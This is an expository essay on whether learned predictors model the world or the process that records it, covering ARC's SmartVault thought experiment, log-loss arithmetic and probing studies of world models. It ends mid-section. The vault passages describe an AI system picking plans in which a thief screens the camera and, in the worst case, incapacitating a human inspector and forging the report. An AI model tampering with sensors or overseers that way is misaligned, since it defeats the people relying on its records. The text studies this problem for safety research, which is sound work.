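# Whether a Learned Predictor Models the World or the Process That Records It

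## Predictors that learn from records

A predictor, in machine learning, is a program that takes in data and returns probabilities for the data that come next. Large language models start out as predictors of text, assigning a probability to every word that could follow the opening of a sentence. Other predictors do the same for video or weather station readings. All of them learn from records, which are the items of data in their training files, such as sensor readings, video frames or web pages. The training run never includes events themselves, meaning things that happen or are the case in the world whether or not anyone records them.

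A predictor trained on records might learn to predict either what happened or what gets recorded. The difference usually doesn't matter, because most records are roughly right, but the two predictions differ when a gauge sticks or a newspaper prints a mistake. Predicting the record becomes dangerous when people use the predictor to choose actions, since some actions improve the record without improving the event.

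### What the training penalty measures

Text predictors work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a predictor reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The file continues with "all". The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token in the file, so −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the file continued with "that", the penalty would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. For the next position, the training procedure gives the predictor the file's own text, regardless of what it guessed. The procedure averages these penalties over long stretches of text and adjusts the predictor's internal weights to lower the average.

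This penalty is log loss, which many texts call cross-entropy loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) identifies it as the training objective of current foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Some video predictors instead output a single next frame, and their training penalises the distance between that frame and the one in the file (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), so their target is also a record.

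Log loss has a property that matters for everything below. Write P for the distribution that the data come from and Q for the predictor's forecast. The average penalty is

$$H(P,Q) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log Q(x)]$$

and, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, it is lowest when Q equals P. Suppose a certain opening continues with one word in seven files out of ten and with another word in the remaining three. A forecast of 0.7 and 0.3 costs 0.61 on average. A bolder forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.76, even though it backs the right favourite. Log loss therefore rewards a predictor for matching frequencies, doubts included.

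But P is a distribution over what the file contains, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence in the file is true. Predictors still learn many truths, because people mostly write that the square root of 4 is 2, and a predictor that gives "2" a high probability has a lower loss. In discussing false statements by language models, Jurafsky and Martin note that the training algorithm rewards predictable text and cannot enforce correctness.

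### Conditioning on earlier data

Conditioning a predictor means holding some data fixed and reading off the probabilities of the rest. Prompting a language model does this. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes a likely next word, and adding "Charles" makes "Darwin" even more likely.

Forecasting well from earlier data often requires guessing something the data do not contain. Astronomers could not explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so they inferred another planet and calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this episode in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to illustrate a variable that is latent for an observer. The equivalent in a learned predictor is a hidden state, a variable that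 the predictor infers about the world but that does not appear in the data.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes conditioning as inference that runs backwards from data to hidden states and then forwards to new data. If a predictor is conditioned on a report that somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it infers that the treasure was very likely there yesterday. Its inferences also depend on what other information it has. In one example, Hubinger moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If it has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fails, and an earthquake becomes more likely.

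When a reader objected under the forum version of the paper, Hubinger and colleagues replied that the backward inference is a way of thinking about the model, and that they did not expect a model to implement it literally. Whether a given network holds hidden states at all is an empirical question, and log loss alone does not guarantee that it does.

### The diamond in the vault

Most later writers start from an example by the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. It has a camera and too many locks, doors and other devices for a person to operate well, so the owner hands the controls to an AI system.

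In that system, a learned predictor takes the camera's past footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate such forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast footage gets the best rating, without any check on the diamond itself.

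One plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal. Another lets a thief take the diamond and cover the lens with a screen showing a diamond on a pedestal. The predictor forecasts the same footage for both plans, so they get the same rating. Both forecasts are correct, because the predictor's task is to forecast the feed. The thief's screen is an example of tampering, which is interference that makes a record differ from the event it is taken to show. A fake diamond on the pedestal would have the same effect.

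To forecast the feed correctly after the camera has stopped showing the room, the predictor has to take account of the screen somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. If the predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, infers the other variables and reads off the later footage, then the inferred variables must include the thief's tampering whenever the forecast relies on it. They say, in quotation marks, that the model "knows" about the tampering, and they call the problem of getting such information out eliciting latent knowledge.

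Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, including some that watch the others, but they don't rely on this. A sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat the extra sensors, and they dislike the prospect of adding sensors indefinitely to protect a diamond from the SmartVault, the system that guards it. They note in a footnote that sending a person to look has a similar problem, because the inspector's written report is one more record. In the worst case, the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and produces the report itself. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans no human understands, but Christiano and colleagues worry that the method will work so well that somebody will build one anyway.

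The vault is a thought experiment that its writers call a simplified caricature. It shows that an accurate forecast of records can coexist with a disaster, but not how often real predictors would face such a case. The worry predates 2021, and Christiano and colleagues credit earlier statements of it, including one called "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger".

### A camera without a lens

In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues extended the vault example to language models. They argued that training a language model on text is essentially the same as training a predictor on a set of cameras, with the procedure that collected the text as the camera. They define a camera as any operation that maps from the world to a data distribution. For a language model, that operation starts with the world, passes through what people put on the internet and then through scraping and filtering, and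 ends with tokens. In the loss formula, P is the distribution this camera produces.

Suppose a storm takes the roof off a school, and the next morning a reporter talks to the caretaker and writes a story for the local paper's website. The story gives the wind speed as 120 km/h, a wrong figure from a neighbour's phone, and omits that the roof was years overdue for repair, because no one mentioned it. Both errors enter the chain before any computer processes the text. This reporter at least meant to inform readers, but the web also carries jokes and short stories about storms, which can look much like news.

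The record changes again on the website, where two days later the editor strikes through 120 and writes 90. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may visit before the correction, after it, or never. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and Jurafsky and Martin report a recent sharp increase in sites that refuse to let language-model builders crawl them for training data. If the paper's owner asks them to stay away, the storm reaches the file only through other people's accounts.

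Developers then filter the pages. They strip out boilerplate, the menus and notices that recur on every page, and a careless rule can remove the dateline too. They also remove duplicates, so if twelve other sites copied the story, the file may keep one copy and lose the evidence of how widely the story spread. Quality filters score each document, often by its likeness to Wikipedia, books and certain trusted sites, and they tend to give lower scores to pages with personal details, such as a story that prints the caretaker's phone number. Safety filters look for abusive language, but Jurafsky and Martin cite evidence that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. If the caretaker speaks such a dialect, the quotation could get the page removed.

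Finally, software splits the remaining text into tokens. The photograph of the roof is lost if the file holds only text. Formatting is often lost too, which leaves the struck-out 120 and the corrected 90 side by side as plain text. The predictor then receives a paragraph with no date, two wind speeds and no sign of which one the editor withdrew.

The missing date is a difference from the vault, where footage arrives in order. Hubinger and colleagues treat the time of collection as another hidden variable for the model to estimate. For some purposes, they recommend something like attaching the date and web address to every document, but they warn that a label is also an observation, which someone may have faked or got wrong.

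The camera also limits what a user can ask for. A prompt that contains the storm story sets the condition that such a text exists among the records, not that the roof came off. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and they contrast asking whether the camera shows a diamond with asking whether there is a diamond. They also ran a small demonstration on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. Prompted with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model continued with an essay saying that no single solution exists. When "ARC Technical Report" preceded the same title, the continuation said that a full solution would follow. The added words made the document more likely to claim a solution, which is different from containing one. These were single samples from a model that had already had further training on human feedback, so they illustrate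 the idea but test it very little.

### The two questions

Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to access the hidden states. Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with a powerful predictor of camera outputs if nobody finds such a way. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an AI system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the training feedback is correct. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which "someone claimed x" has a different form from "x" in the training data. It states requirements for the software that would rewrite the data this way but does not supply it.

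Two questions recur in this literature. The first is whether training favours an event model, which treats each record as showing what happened, or a camera model, which also represents how records go wrong. The second is what happens when people use the trained predictor, for instance to answer questions about the storm or to choose who gets into the vault.

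## Modelling the events and modelling the recording process

Robot engineers separate the state of the world from a sensor's readings of it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* sets out their standard formalism, in which one probability distribution governs how the state changes and another governs what an agent observes in each state. The agent has to infer the state from its observations so far. The same separation allows exact definitions of surface models, event models and camera models.

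### The definitions

Let $o$ be a record and $s$ a hidden state of the world. A camera model gives the record the probability

$$p(o) = \sum_s p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$, and $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the recording process produces $o$ when the world is in that state. The sum is over all possible states of the world. If the predictor has earlier records, the probability of $s$ given those records replaces $p(s)$.

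In an event model, $o$ is a fixed, faultless function of $s$, written $o = f(s)$. "Faultless" means that whatever the record reports is true, though it may leave things out. A river gauge, for example, gives the height of the water but not its colour, so many different states of the river produce the same reading. The probability $p(o \mid s)$ is 1 if $o = f(s)$ and 0 otherwise, so $p(o)$ is the total probability of the states that $f$ maps to $o$.

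A surface model has no $s$. It computes the probability of the next record directly from earlier records, like a table of how often each word follows the two words before it. Such a model can be very large and accurate.

### A river gauge that jams

An example with invented numbers shows how the models differ. A gauge sends one reading a day, either "high" or "normal". The river rises on 999 of every 1,000 storm days, but debris jams the gauge on 5% of storm days, and a jammed gauge reads "normal". The task is to forecast the reading on a day known to be stormy.

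The event model gives "high" a probability of 0.999, because it assumes the reading always matches the river. In the camera model, a "high" reading requires both a high river and a working gauge, so the probability is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.95. A surface model that has only counted past readings also gives about 0.95, since that is how often "high" appears in the file on storm days.

The forecast therefore doesn't distinguish the surface model from the camera model. Suppose the reading then arrives as "normal". In the event model, the river must be at its normal level. In the camera model, either the river is high and the gauge has jammed, with probability 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05, or the river is normal, with probability 0.001. The jam is about fifty times as likely, so the camera model gives a probability of 0.98 that the river is high. The surface model has no variable for the river,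 so the reading only changes its forecasts of further records.

If jams last until somebody clears the debris, the camera model also forecasts "normal" for the next day, along with newspaper stories about flooded cellars. The event model forecasts "normal" without the stories. A surface model could match the camera model if the file held enough cases of normal readings followed by flood stories, but it would have no basis for predicting the first such case.

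A camera model doesn't need to include chance in the recording. If the hidden state $s$ lists both the height of the river and whether the gauge is jammed, it determines the reading. This is still a camera model, because part of $s$ describes how the record goes wrong. The distinction is clearer if we split $s$ into $w$, the events that the record is taken to show, and $c$, the condition of the recording process. An event model has only $w$, while a camera model also has $c$ and can make it depend on $w$, as it must if storms jam gauges.

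### A camera model contains a world model

The camera model's figure of 0.95 depends on the figure 0.999. The camera model includes everything the event model contains about storms and rivers, as the factor $p(s)$, and adds an account of the gauge. A predictor that has learned the camera model has therefore learned about both the world and its sensor. If it had learned only about the gauge, it could not forecast the gauge's jams, because storms cause them.

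Hubinger and colleagues make the same argument about video. A good predictor of footage needs some model of the world outside the frame, because any part of the world could influence the camera later. Their example is the wall the camera is mounted on. The wall never appears in the footage, but the footage would change a great deal if it collapsed.

They also use this argument against the idea that a language model simulates only the author of a text. What people write depends on their surroundings, so predicting their writing well requires some model of those surroundings. They expect this model to be incomplete, because extra detail about the world improves token prediction by less and less. They therefore expect a trained model to represent writers' immediate surroundings in more detail than distant matters. If they are right, a language model's $p(s)$ might describe newsrooms in much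 more detail than river beds.

### What a network represents and what its output predicts

Discussions of "world models" often conflate the question of which variables a network computes internally with the question of what its output assigns probabilities to.

After the "normal" reading in the storm, the camera model has an internal probability of 0.98 that the river is high, but it still predicts "normal" for the next day's reading. Its internal estimate of the river is accurate, but someone who took its output as a forecast of the river would stay at home and be flooded. Before the reading arrives, the event model's 0.999 is a poor forecast of the reading but exactly right for the river.

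Finding a variable for the river's height inside a network is evidence against a surface model, but it does not distinguish an event model from a camera model, because both would have that variable. Accurate forecasts of the readings alone do not rule out even a surface model.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* distinguishes models that predict future observations from "latent-space" models, which learn a compact representation and predict how it evolves. A latent-space model does not have to predict every pixel. But it computes its representation from past observations and actions, so a jammed gauge affects the representation too, and predicting the representation is still not the same as predicting events.

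### Hard cases

The gauge is an easy case because everybody agrees on what it should show. Other records are less clear.

Strong light can scatter inside a lens and leave bright discs across the picture, an effect called lens flare. An event model has to treat the discs as glowing objects in the scene, so it predicts that they will stay in place among the trees when the camera pans. A camera model ties them to the angle between the lens and the sun, so it predicts that they will slide across the frame during the pan and disappear when a cloud covers the sun. A surface model predicts that they will do whatever discs did in similar footage. The discs are clearly part of the record and not the event, because nobody could find one by walking to the spot. They are still useful evidence about the world, since they show that there is a bright light near the edge of the frame.

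Suppose a photo agency stamps its name across a picture of some hills. An event model would have to represent the letters as faint objects in the air above the hills. In a camera model, the letters come from the agency's software, so they should appear in the same place on its other pictures, whatever the subject. A surface model predicts the letters nearly as well, because the first half of the name is enough to predict the rest. The event and the recording process are easy to separate as long as the hills are the event of interest. But the stamping is also an event, and the picture records it accurately. Whether the letters count as a fault depends on which event the picture is taken to show, so the definitions only work once someone has specified that event.

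Dates raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a newspaper moves its archive to a new website in 2019, and the software stamps every old article with the day of the move, so a report of a 2009 flood is dated 2019. An event model puts the flood in 2019 and expects other pages from that year to mention it. A camera model can infer from the rest of the article, perhaps from the name of a mayor who left office in 2011, that the flood is older than the stamp, but it still forecasts "2019" for the date line of the next archive page. A surface model makes the same forecast because the neighbouring pages have that date. The record is wrong if the date line is meant to give the day of publication. Some sites print the day of the last change instead, in which case the record is right and the reader has misinterpreted it.

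A novel is a harder case because it isn't a report of real events, even a faulty one, so the line between event and record is unclear. Suppose a novel describes a river flooding in chapter three. An event model that treats the description as fact raises the probability of flood reports from the county where the novel is set. A camera model has a novelist among its hidden states, so the description changes its forecast of later chapters but not of the county's newspapers. A surface model continues the text in the same style. The camera model also has to track who drowned in chapter three to forecast chapter ten, so it needs hidden states for the story as well as for the novelist.

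A hoax report is false, so it is clearly distinct from what happened. Suppose someone posts an invented report that a dam has burst, written like ordinary news. An event model treats the report as true and forecasts pages about the rescue. A camera model divides its probability between a burst dam and a hoaxer, and so gives some probability to a denial the next day. A surface model continues the page as news stories usually continue. But hoaxes have real effects. If people leave town because of the post, honest reports of an evacuation enter the file, and an event model would treat them as confirmation that the dam burst.

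Finally, a scraper might keep only the first part of each long page, so that a flood report stops mid-sentence. An event model that treats the record as the whole report forecasts the rest of the sentence and gives the sudden end almost no probability. A camera model gives the end substantial probability at the usual length because it has a variable for the scraper's limit. A surface model does the same from the pattern of lengths alone. It is debatable whether the cut is a fault, since people don't call it an error when a photograph stops at the edge of its frame. A cut at a fixed length is a fixed function of the page and adds nothing false, so an event model could include it if "the first part of the page" were what the record should show.

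### Hidden states in a video predictor

Early experiments on whether trained networks infer hidden states used board games. Starting in 2023, researchers decoded the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of networks trained on lists of moves. More recent work uses richer data.

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, trained a network with 7 billion parameters on 3 million video clips. The network learned to predict patches of pixels from other patches in sequences of two to four frames. They then looked for motion, objects and depth, which pixel data doesn't record directly.

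One method for finding motion adds a faint dot to one patch of a frame and runs the predictor with and without the dot, also giving it a few patches of the real next frame. The method estimates that the patch moved to the place in the next frame where the predicted probabilities change most. On DAVIS, a set of real videos, the average distance between estimated and true positions was 11.18, against 20.18 for SEA-RAFT, a network trained on labelled examples of motion. On Kubric, a set of computer-generated videos, the method's average distance was also smaller, 5.06 against 6.54, but SEA-RAFT had a better overall tracking score, 75.06 against 65.49.

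To find objects, Kotar and colleagues copied a small patch to a new position in the next frame and let the predictor fill in the rest. If the patch came from a cup, the whole cup tended to move with it, and the pixels that moved together gave the object's outline. These outlines had an average overlap of 0.58 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. SAM, a specialised segmentation network, reached 0.62. After further training with motion data added to the video, the predictor reached 0.65.

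To estimate depth, the researchers gave the predictor a description of a sideways camera movement and had it predict the new view. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the size of each shift gives the distance. With the motion data added, 87.3% of the estimates on a standard indoor test fell within the usual margin of error, against 85.7% for the best competing self-supervised method in the comparison.

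These results are hard to explain if the predictor only continues familiar patterns of pixels, because it gave sensible answers about movements that never took place. But the basic methods for objects and depth used SEA-RAFT to measure the shifts, so some of the skill came from an outside tool. Given a single picture of a person in mid-stride, the pixel predictor also often forecast a next frame in which nothing moved. Training it to forecast the motion first made this error less common.

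In the depth experiment, the predictor could hold the scene fixed while the camera's position changed. That position is part of the recording process, so this ability is one part of a camera model. However, the researchers supplied the camera movements, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would infer them unaided. It also didn't test how the predictor handles a camera that malfunctions.

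### Orbits without Newton

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a network has found the state that physicists would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of their coordinates. The forecasts had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

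In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine the next position. If the network worked with these quantities, it should learn other functions of them from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on 1% of the true gravitational forces on planets in our solar system, and its force predictions were poor. They then trained it to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass and did not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

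They also ran a more general test with 100 small artificial tasks whose right answers were simple functions of the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states. They found a comparable pattern in Othello. When a network trained on moves had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal next moves. The network had kept roughly as much of the board as it needed to predict the next recorded move.

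Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins are unrelated at the start of training, so the network has to learn that they are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86 between its token representations and the real positions.

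They then trained networks on simpler simulated orbits with continuous coordinates. To see what the networks computed, they used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. When a network received 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it received just two, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The networks that received 100 positions made better long-range forecasts.

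Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse solution as curve fitting and the force solution as physics. By the definitions above, both involve hidden states, since the length of an ellipse never appears in a list of coordinates. So the disagreement is mostly about which hidden states a network infers, and the distinction between a surface model and an event model is unclear in a case like this. The two papers also measure different things. A probe shows that a quantity can be read off a network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses it on a new task, so a network could pass the probe and fail the task.

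Neither study can distinguish a model of the events from a model of the recording process. Apart from rounding into bins, every coordinate in the files of Vafa and colleagues was correct. Liu and colleagues added random errors to their networks' input positions to make the forecasts more stable, but they scored each forecast against the true next position. A file of river readings has no true values to score against, because the target reading comes from the same gauge as the inputs.

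### Sequences and stories with a known hidden state

The clearest tests use data whose hidden states the researchers designed themselves. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out the current position in the cycle. If the first two digits are both 1, the second must be the random digit, so the next is certain to be 0.

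After "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", they are also equally likely, but for a different reason: the observer can't tell whether the random digit has just gone by or is still two steps away. A predictor that stored only the odds for the next digit would treat the two cases alike and do worse on later digits. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, which Shai and colleagues call the belief state. If $\eta$ is the current list of probabilities and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the updated list is

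$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

They trained small networks on such processes and looked for belief states in the networks' internal representations. One process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token.

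Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, repeated the test on six ordinary language models that had never trained on these processes. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, and failed when the researchers shuffled the correct answers. When they changed the language models' internal activity to match a different belief state, the forecasts shifted to what that state implied.

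The rival explanation is that the models use only the last few letters, and the evidence against it is weaker than the probe scores suggest. Forecasts from Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. The smallest model often did no better than a predictor that uses only one. The probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences that had only short-range structure, so part of the high $R^2$ can arise without longer-range structure. Balcells and colleagues left open whether the extra information in the belief state affects forecasts beyond the next letter.

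These processes fit the formula for a camera model, with a hidden state and a probability of each token given that state. But their hidden states don't represent anything, so there is no event for a token to misreport. Text about a situation is closer to the real question. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes writing as a process in which the world passes through a series of states and someone puts them into words, so predicting text well involves working out the states. In one experiment, small language models processed instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, and a linear probe recovered the exact contents of about 75% of the beakers, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumed nothing changed. In text adventure games, the probe reached 95 to 97%, though simple baselines also did well.

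When Andreas presented this work, an audience member asked how he could tell that the probe was detecting the state itself and not something correlated with it. He replied that the models were probably keeping, for each object, the most recent text about it and what that text implied, and that these representations are structured and affect what the models write. His concession matters here because "the door is locked" and "the text has described the door as locked" are different hidden states. The text in his experiments is reliable, so the two coincide. Separating them would require stories in which the text is sometimes wrong about the door.

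## Why faulty records push training towards a model of the recording process

In the river example, the event model is right about the river but does badly in training. Log loss compares its forecast of 0.999 with a file in which "high" appears on only about 95% of storm days, so each gauge jam increases the model's loss.

### What the jams cost

If $P$ is the distribution of the readings and $Q$ is a predictor's forecast, the average loss is the sum of two terms:

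$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q), \quad\text{where}\quad D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the readings, the loss that remains when the forecast matches their frequencies exactly. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from forecasting $Q$ when the readings follow $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. An event model incurs this extra loss wherever events and records have different frequencies.

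Suppose the gauge reads "high" on 95% of storm days and "normal" on the other 5%. When it reads "high", the event model's penalty is −ln 0.999, or 0.001, and the camera model's is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. When it reads "normal", the event model's penalty is −ln 0.001, or 6.91, and the camera model's is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. The event model therefore does slightly better on 95% of storm days and much worse on the rest. Its expected loss is about 0.346 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 0.199 for the camera model. The gap before rounding is 0.148 nats, or 0.21 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms).

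A compression program that uses a predictor's forecasts can store the readings in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on them, measured in bits. The readings therefore take up 0.21 fewer bits per storm day with the camera model. But the camera model itself is longer, because it has to describe the jams. If that description takes 100 extra bits, the shorter readings save that many bits after about 470 storm days, which is more than 23 years for a single gauge with 20 storm days a year. If the file covers 100 gauges that all jam in the same way, it needs only one description of the jams, and the shorter readings save 100 bits in about three months.

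In actual training, a network has a fixed number of weights, and the loss formula doesn't penalize longer descriptions. The 100 bits stand in for whatever tendency training has to settle on simple solutions, and the right figure for a real network is unknown.

### A way out for the event model

The event model can avoid the penalty by being wrong about the river. If its estimate of how often storms raise the river drops from 99.9% to 95%, its forecasts of the gauge readings match the file and its loss falls to 0.199. Nobody could detect this mistake from the gauge readings alone.

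Other records of the same river can reveal a jammed gauge. Suppose a local newspaper prints a flood story after 90% of days with a high river. It also prints one after 10% of days with a normal river, looking back at older floods. When the gauge jams, the adjusted event model treats the "normal" reading as correct and assigns a story probability 0.1. But stories follow about 88% of "normal" readings in storms, because nearly all of those readings come from a jammed gauge. The extra loss is about 1.7 nats on each such day, or 0.09 nats averaged over all storm days, which restores more than half of the original gap.

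The event model could then make a second adjustment and assume that storms often cause floods while the river is at its normal level. But it would need further adjustments to explain insurance claims and road closures, while the camera model explains all these records with one fact about the gauge. The pressure towards a camera model is therefore strongest when several kinds of record cover the same events.

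A surface model that only counts past readings also has a loss of 0.199, so the gauge's readings alone don't favor the camera model over it. With more kinds of record, the surface model has to learn each combination of readings, stories and claims separately. Hubinger and colleagues claim more generally that, to do well in training, a language model needs to understand both the facts about the world and how those facts influence the data stream.

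### Rare faults

The camera model's advantage shrinks quickly as jams become rarer. The figures below include the one storm day in 1,000 when the river actually stays normal. The calculations above rounded this away, so the 5% row differs slightly from the earlier result.

| Storm days with a jam | Extra loss of the event model per storm day (nats) | Storm days needed to repay 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
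| 20% | 0.89 | 78 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 460 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 4,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 180,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.000005 | 14 million |

Between the last two rows, jams become ten times rarer and the extra loss becomes about eighty times smaller. The event model already assigns some probability to "normal" readings because the river sometimes fails to rise, and jams much rarer than that hardly change how often the gauge reads "normal". If the gauge never jams, the two models make the same forecasts and have the same loss.

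If a gauge fails only in the worst flood of a century, mispredicting its faulty readings adds almost nothing to the average loss, even though that is when people most need to know the height of the river. A predictor could still learn about the fault from other sources, such as an engineer's report on why gauges of that type fail, but the gauge's own readings would provide almost no pressure to do so.

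### Faults with a pattern and faults without one

In the calculation so far, the camera model has learned only that "normal" appears on 5% of storm days. It can't tell which storms will jam the gauge. Suppose that jams happen only when strong wind strips the trees upstream, and that the file includes wind readings. A camera model that represents the wind and the leaves can forecast almost every reading, and its loss falls from about 0.20 nats to less than 0.01. This gain of 0.19 is larger than the gain from learning the jam rate. If the file has no wind readings, the same jams look random, and modelling the leaves and debris in detail doesn't improve the forecast of the next reading.

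In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on files containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. In some files the errors were random, and in others they followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov then compared the probability each network assigned to the correct answer with the total probability it assigned to every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. A network that only matched the frequencies in the file would give the correct answer 50% of the combined probability.

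With random errors, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a 59.0% share, while smaller networks showed no preference in the main set of files. With consistent false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to answer length. In a further experiment on larger networks, the correct answer's share fell from 5 points above the frequency-matching level to 7 points below it when the errors followed a false rule that the network could learn to apply.

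Log loss would be lowest at 50%, so the networks' preference for correct answers in the first experiment is a failure to match the file. The networks learned the correct method more easily than the scattered errors. They had no such difficulty with systematic errors, as expected from the gauge example, because a systematic error is a regularity of the records like any other. This doesn't show that the networks had a separate variable for the truth. Krestnikov's results also weaken the description-length argument a little, because two experiments designed to show that compression causes the preference for correct answers failed to do so.

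### Details of the recording that nobody needs

Log loss scores a predictor on every token, including choices between synonyms and the placement of commas. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use some of its limited capacity on such "fiddly details", which contribute little to the tasks people want it to perform. They don't expect this to waste much capacity, because the details are easier to predict than large-scale events, and once a model has learned them, it has to model those events to improve further. They also suggest that if a model can direct its capacity to whatever a prompt requires, a prompt that settles the formatting and tone leaves fewer details to predict.

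Both replies are untested expectations, and both concern capability, since their goal is for predictors to compete with other kinds of AI system. The first reply also assumes that a model can finish learning the details, but some details never become predictable. For example, a web page may contain the serial number of a random product, which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) describe in *Physics of Language Models* as useless to a language model.

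Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much such material reduces a network's capacity to store useful facts. They trained networks on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of biographical fact each network stored per parameter. They then mixed in biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the network could learn almost nothing about them. When these junk biographies made up seven of every eight training tokens and the network saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. When it saw each useful fact 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

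The researchers also found that putting the same special token before every useful biography reduced the factor of 20 to 2, and when the network saw each fact 300 times, the damage disappeared. They never told the network what the token meant. It learned that text after the token was worth storing, which is a simple piece of knowledge about a source. However, "useful" in this experiment means frequent, and no biography was false, so the experiment shows that networks can learn which source is worth remembering but doesn't test whether they can learn which source is accurate.

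Some details of the recording process may become more useful to a predictor over time. For example, if a filter removes exact duplicates from the file, a text that opens like a page the predictor has already trained on should differ from that page further on. The predictor has no reason to expect this unless it has learned something about the filter. In a comment on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, Jacob Pfau argued that stricter cleaning of training data increases the benefit of situational awareness, a model's understanding of how it fits into the world. Hubinger agreed that situational awareness is relevant to predicting text and pointed to a footnote that lists modelling the data curation process among its possible benefits. But he expects it to matter less for predicting text than in training where a model acts directly in the world.

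### Sources with a track record

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether networks can learn which source is accurate. They gave each of 4,000 famous people an alias, a random string of letters. They then trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions that linked an alias to a person and on questions and answers about the aliases. For example, a definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, and a question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "queen".

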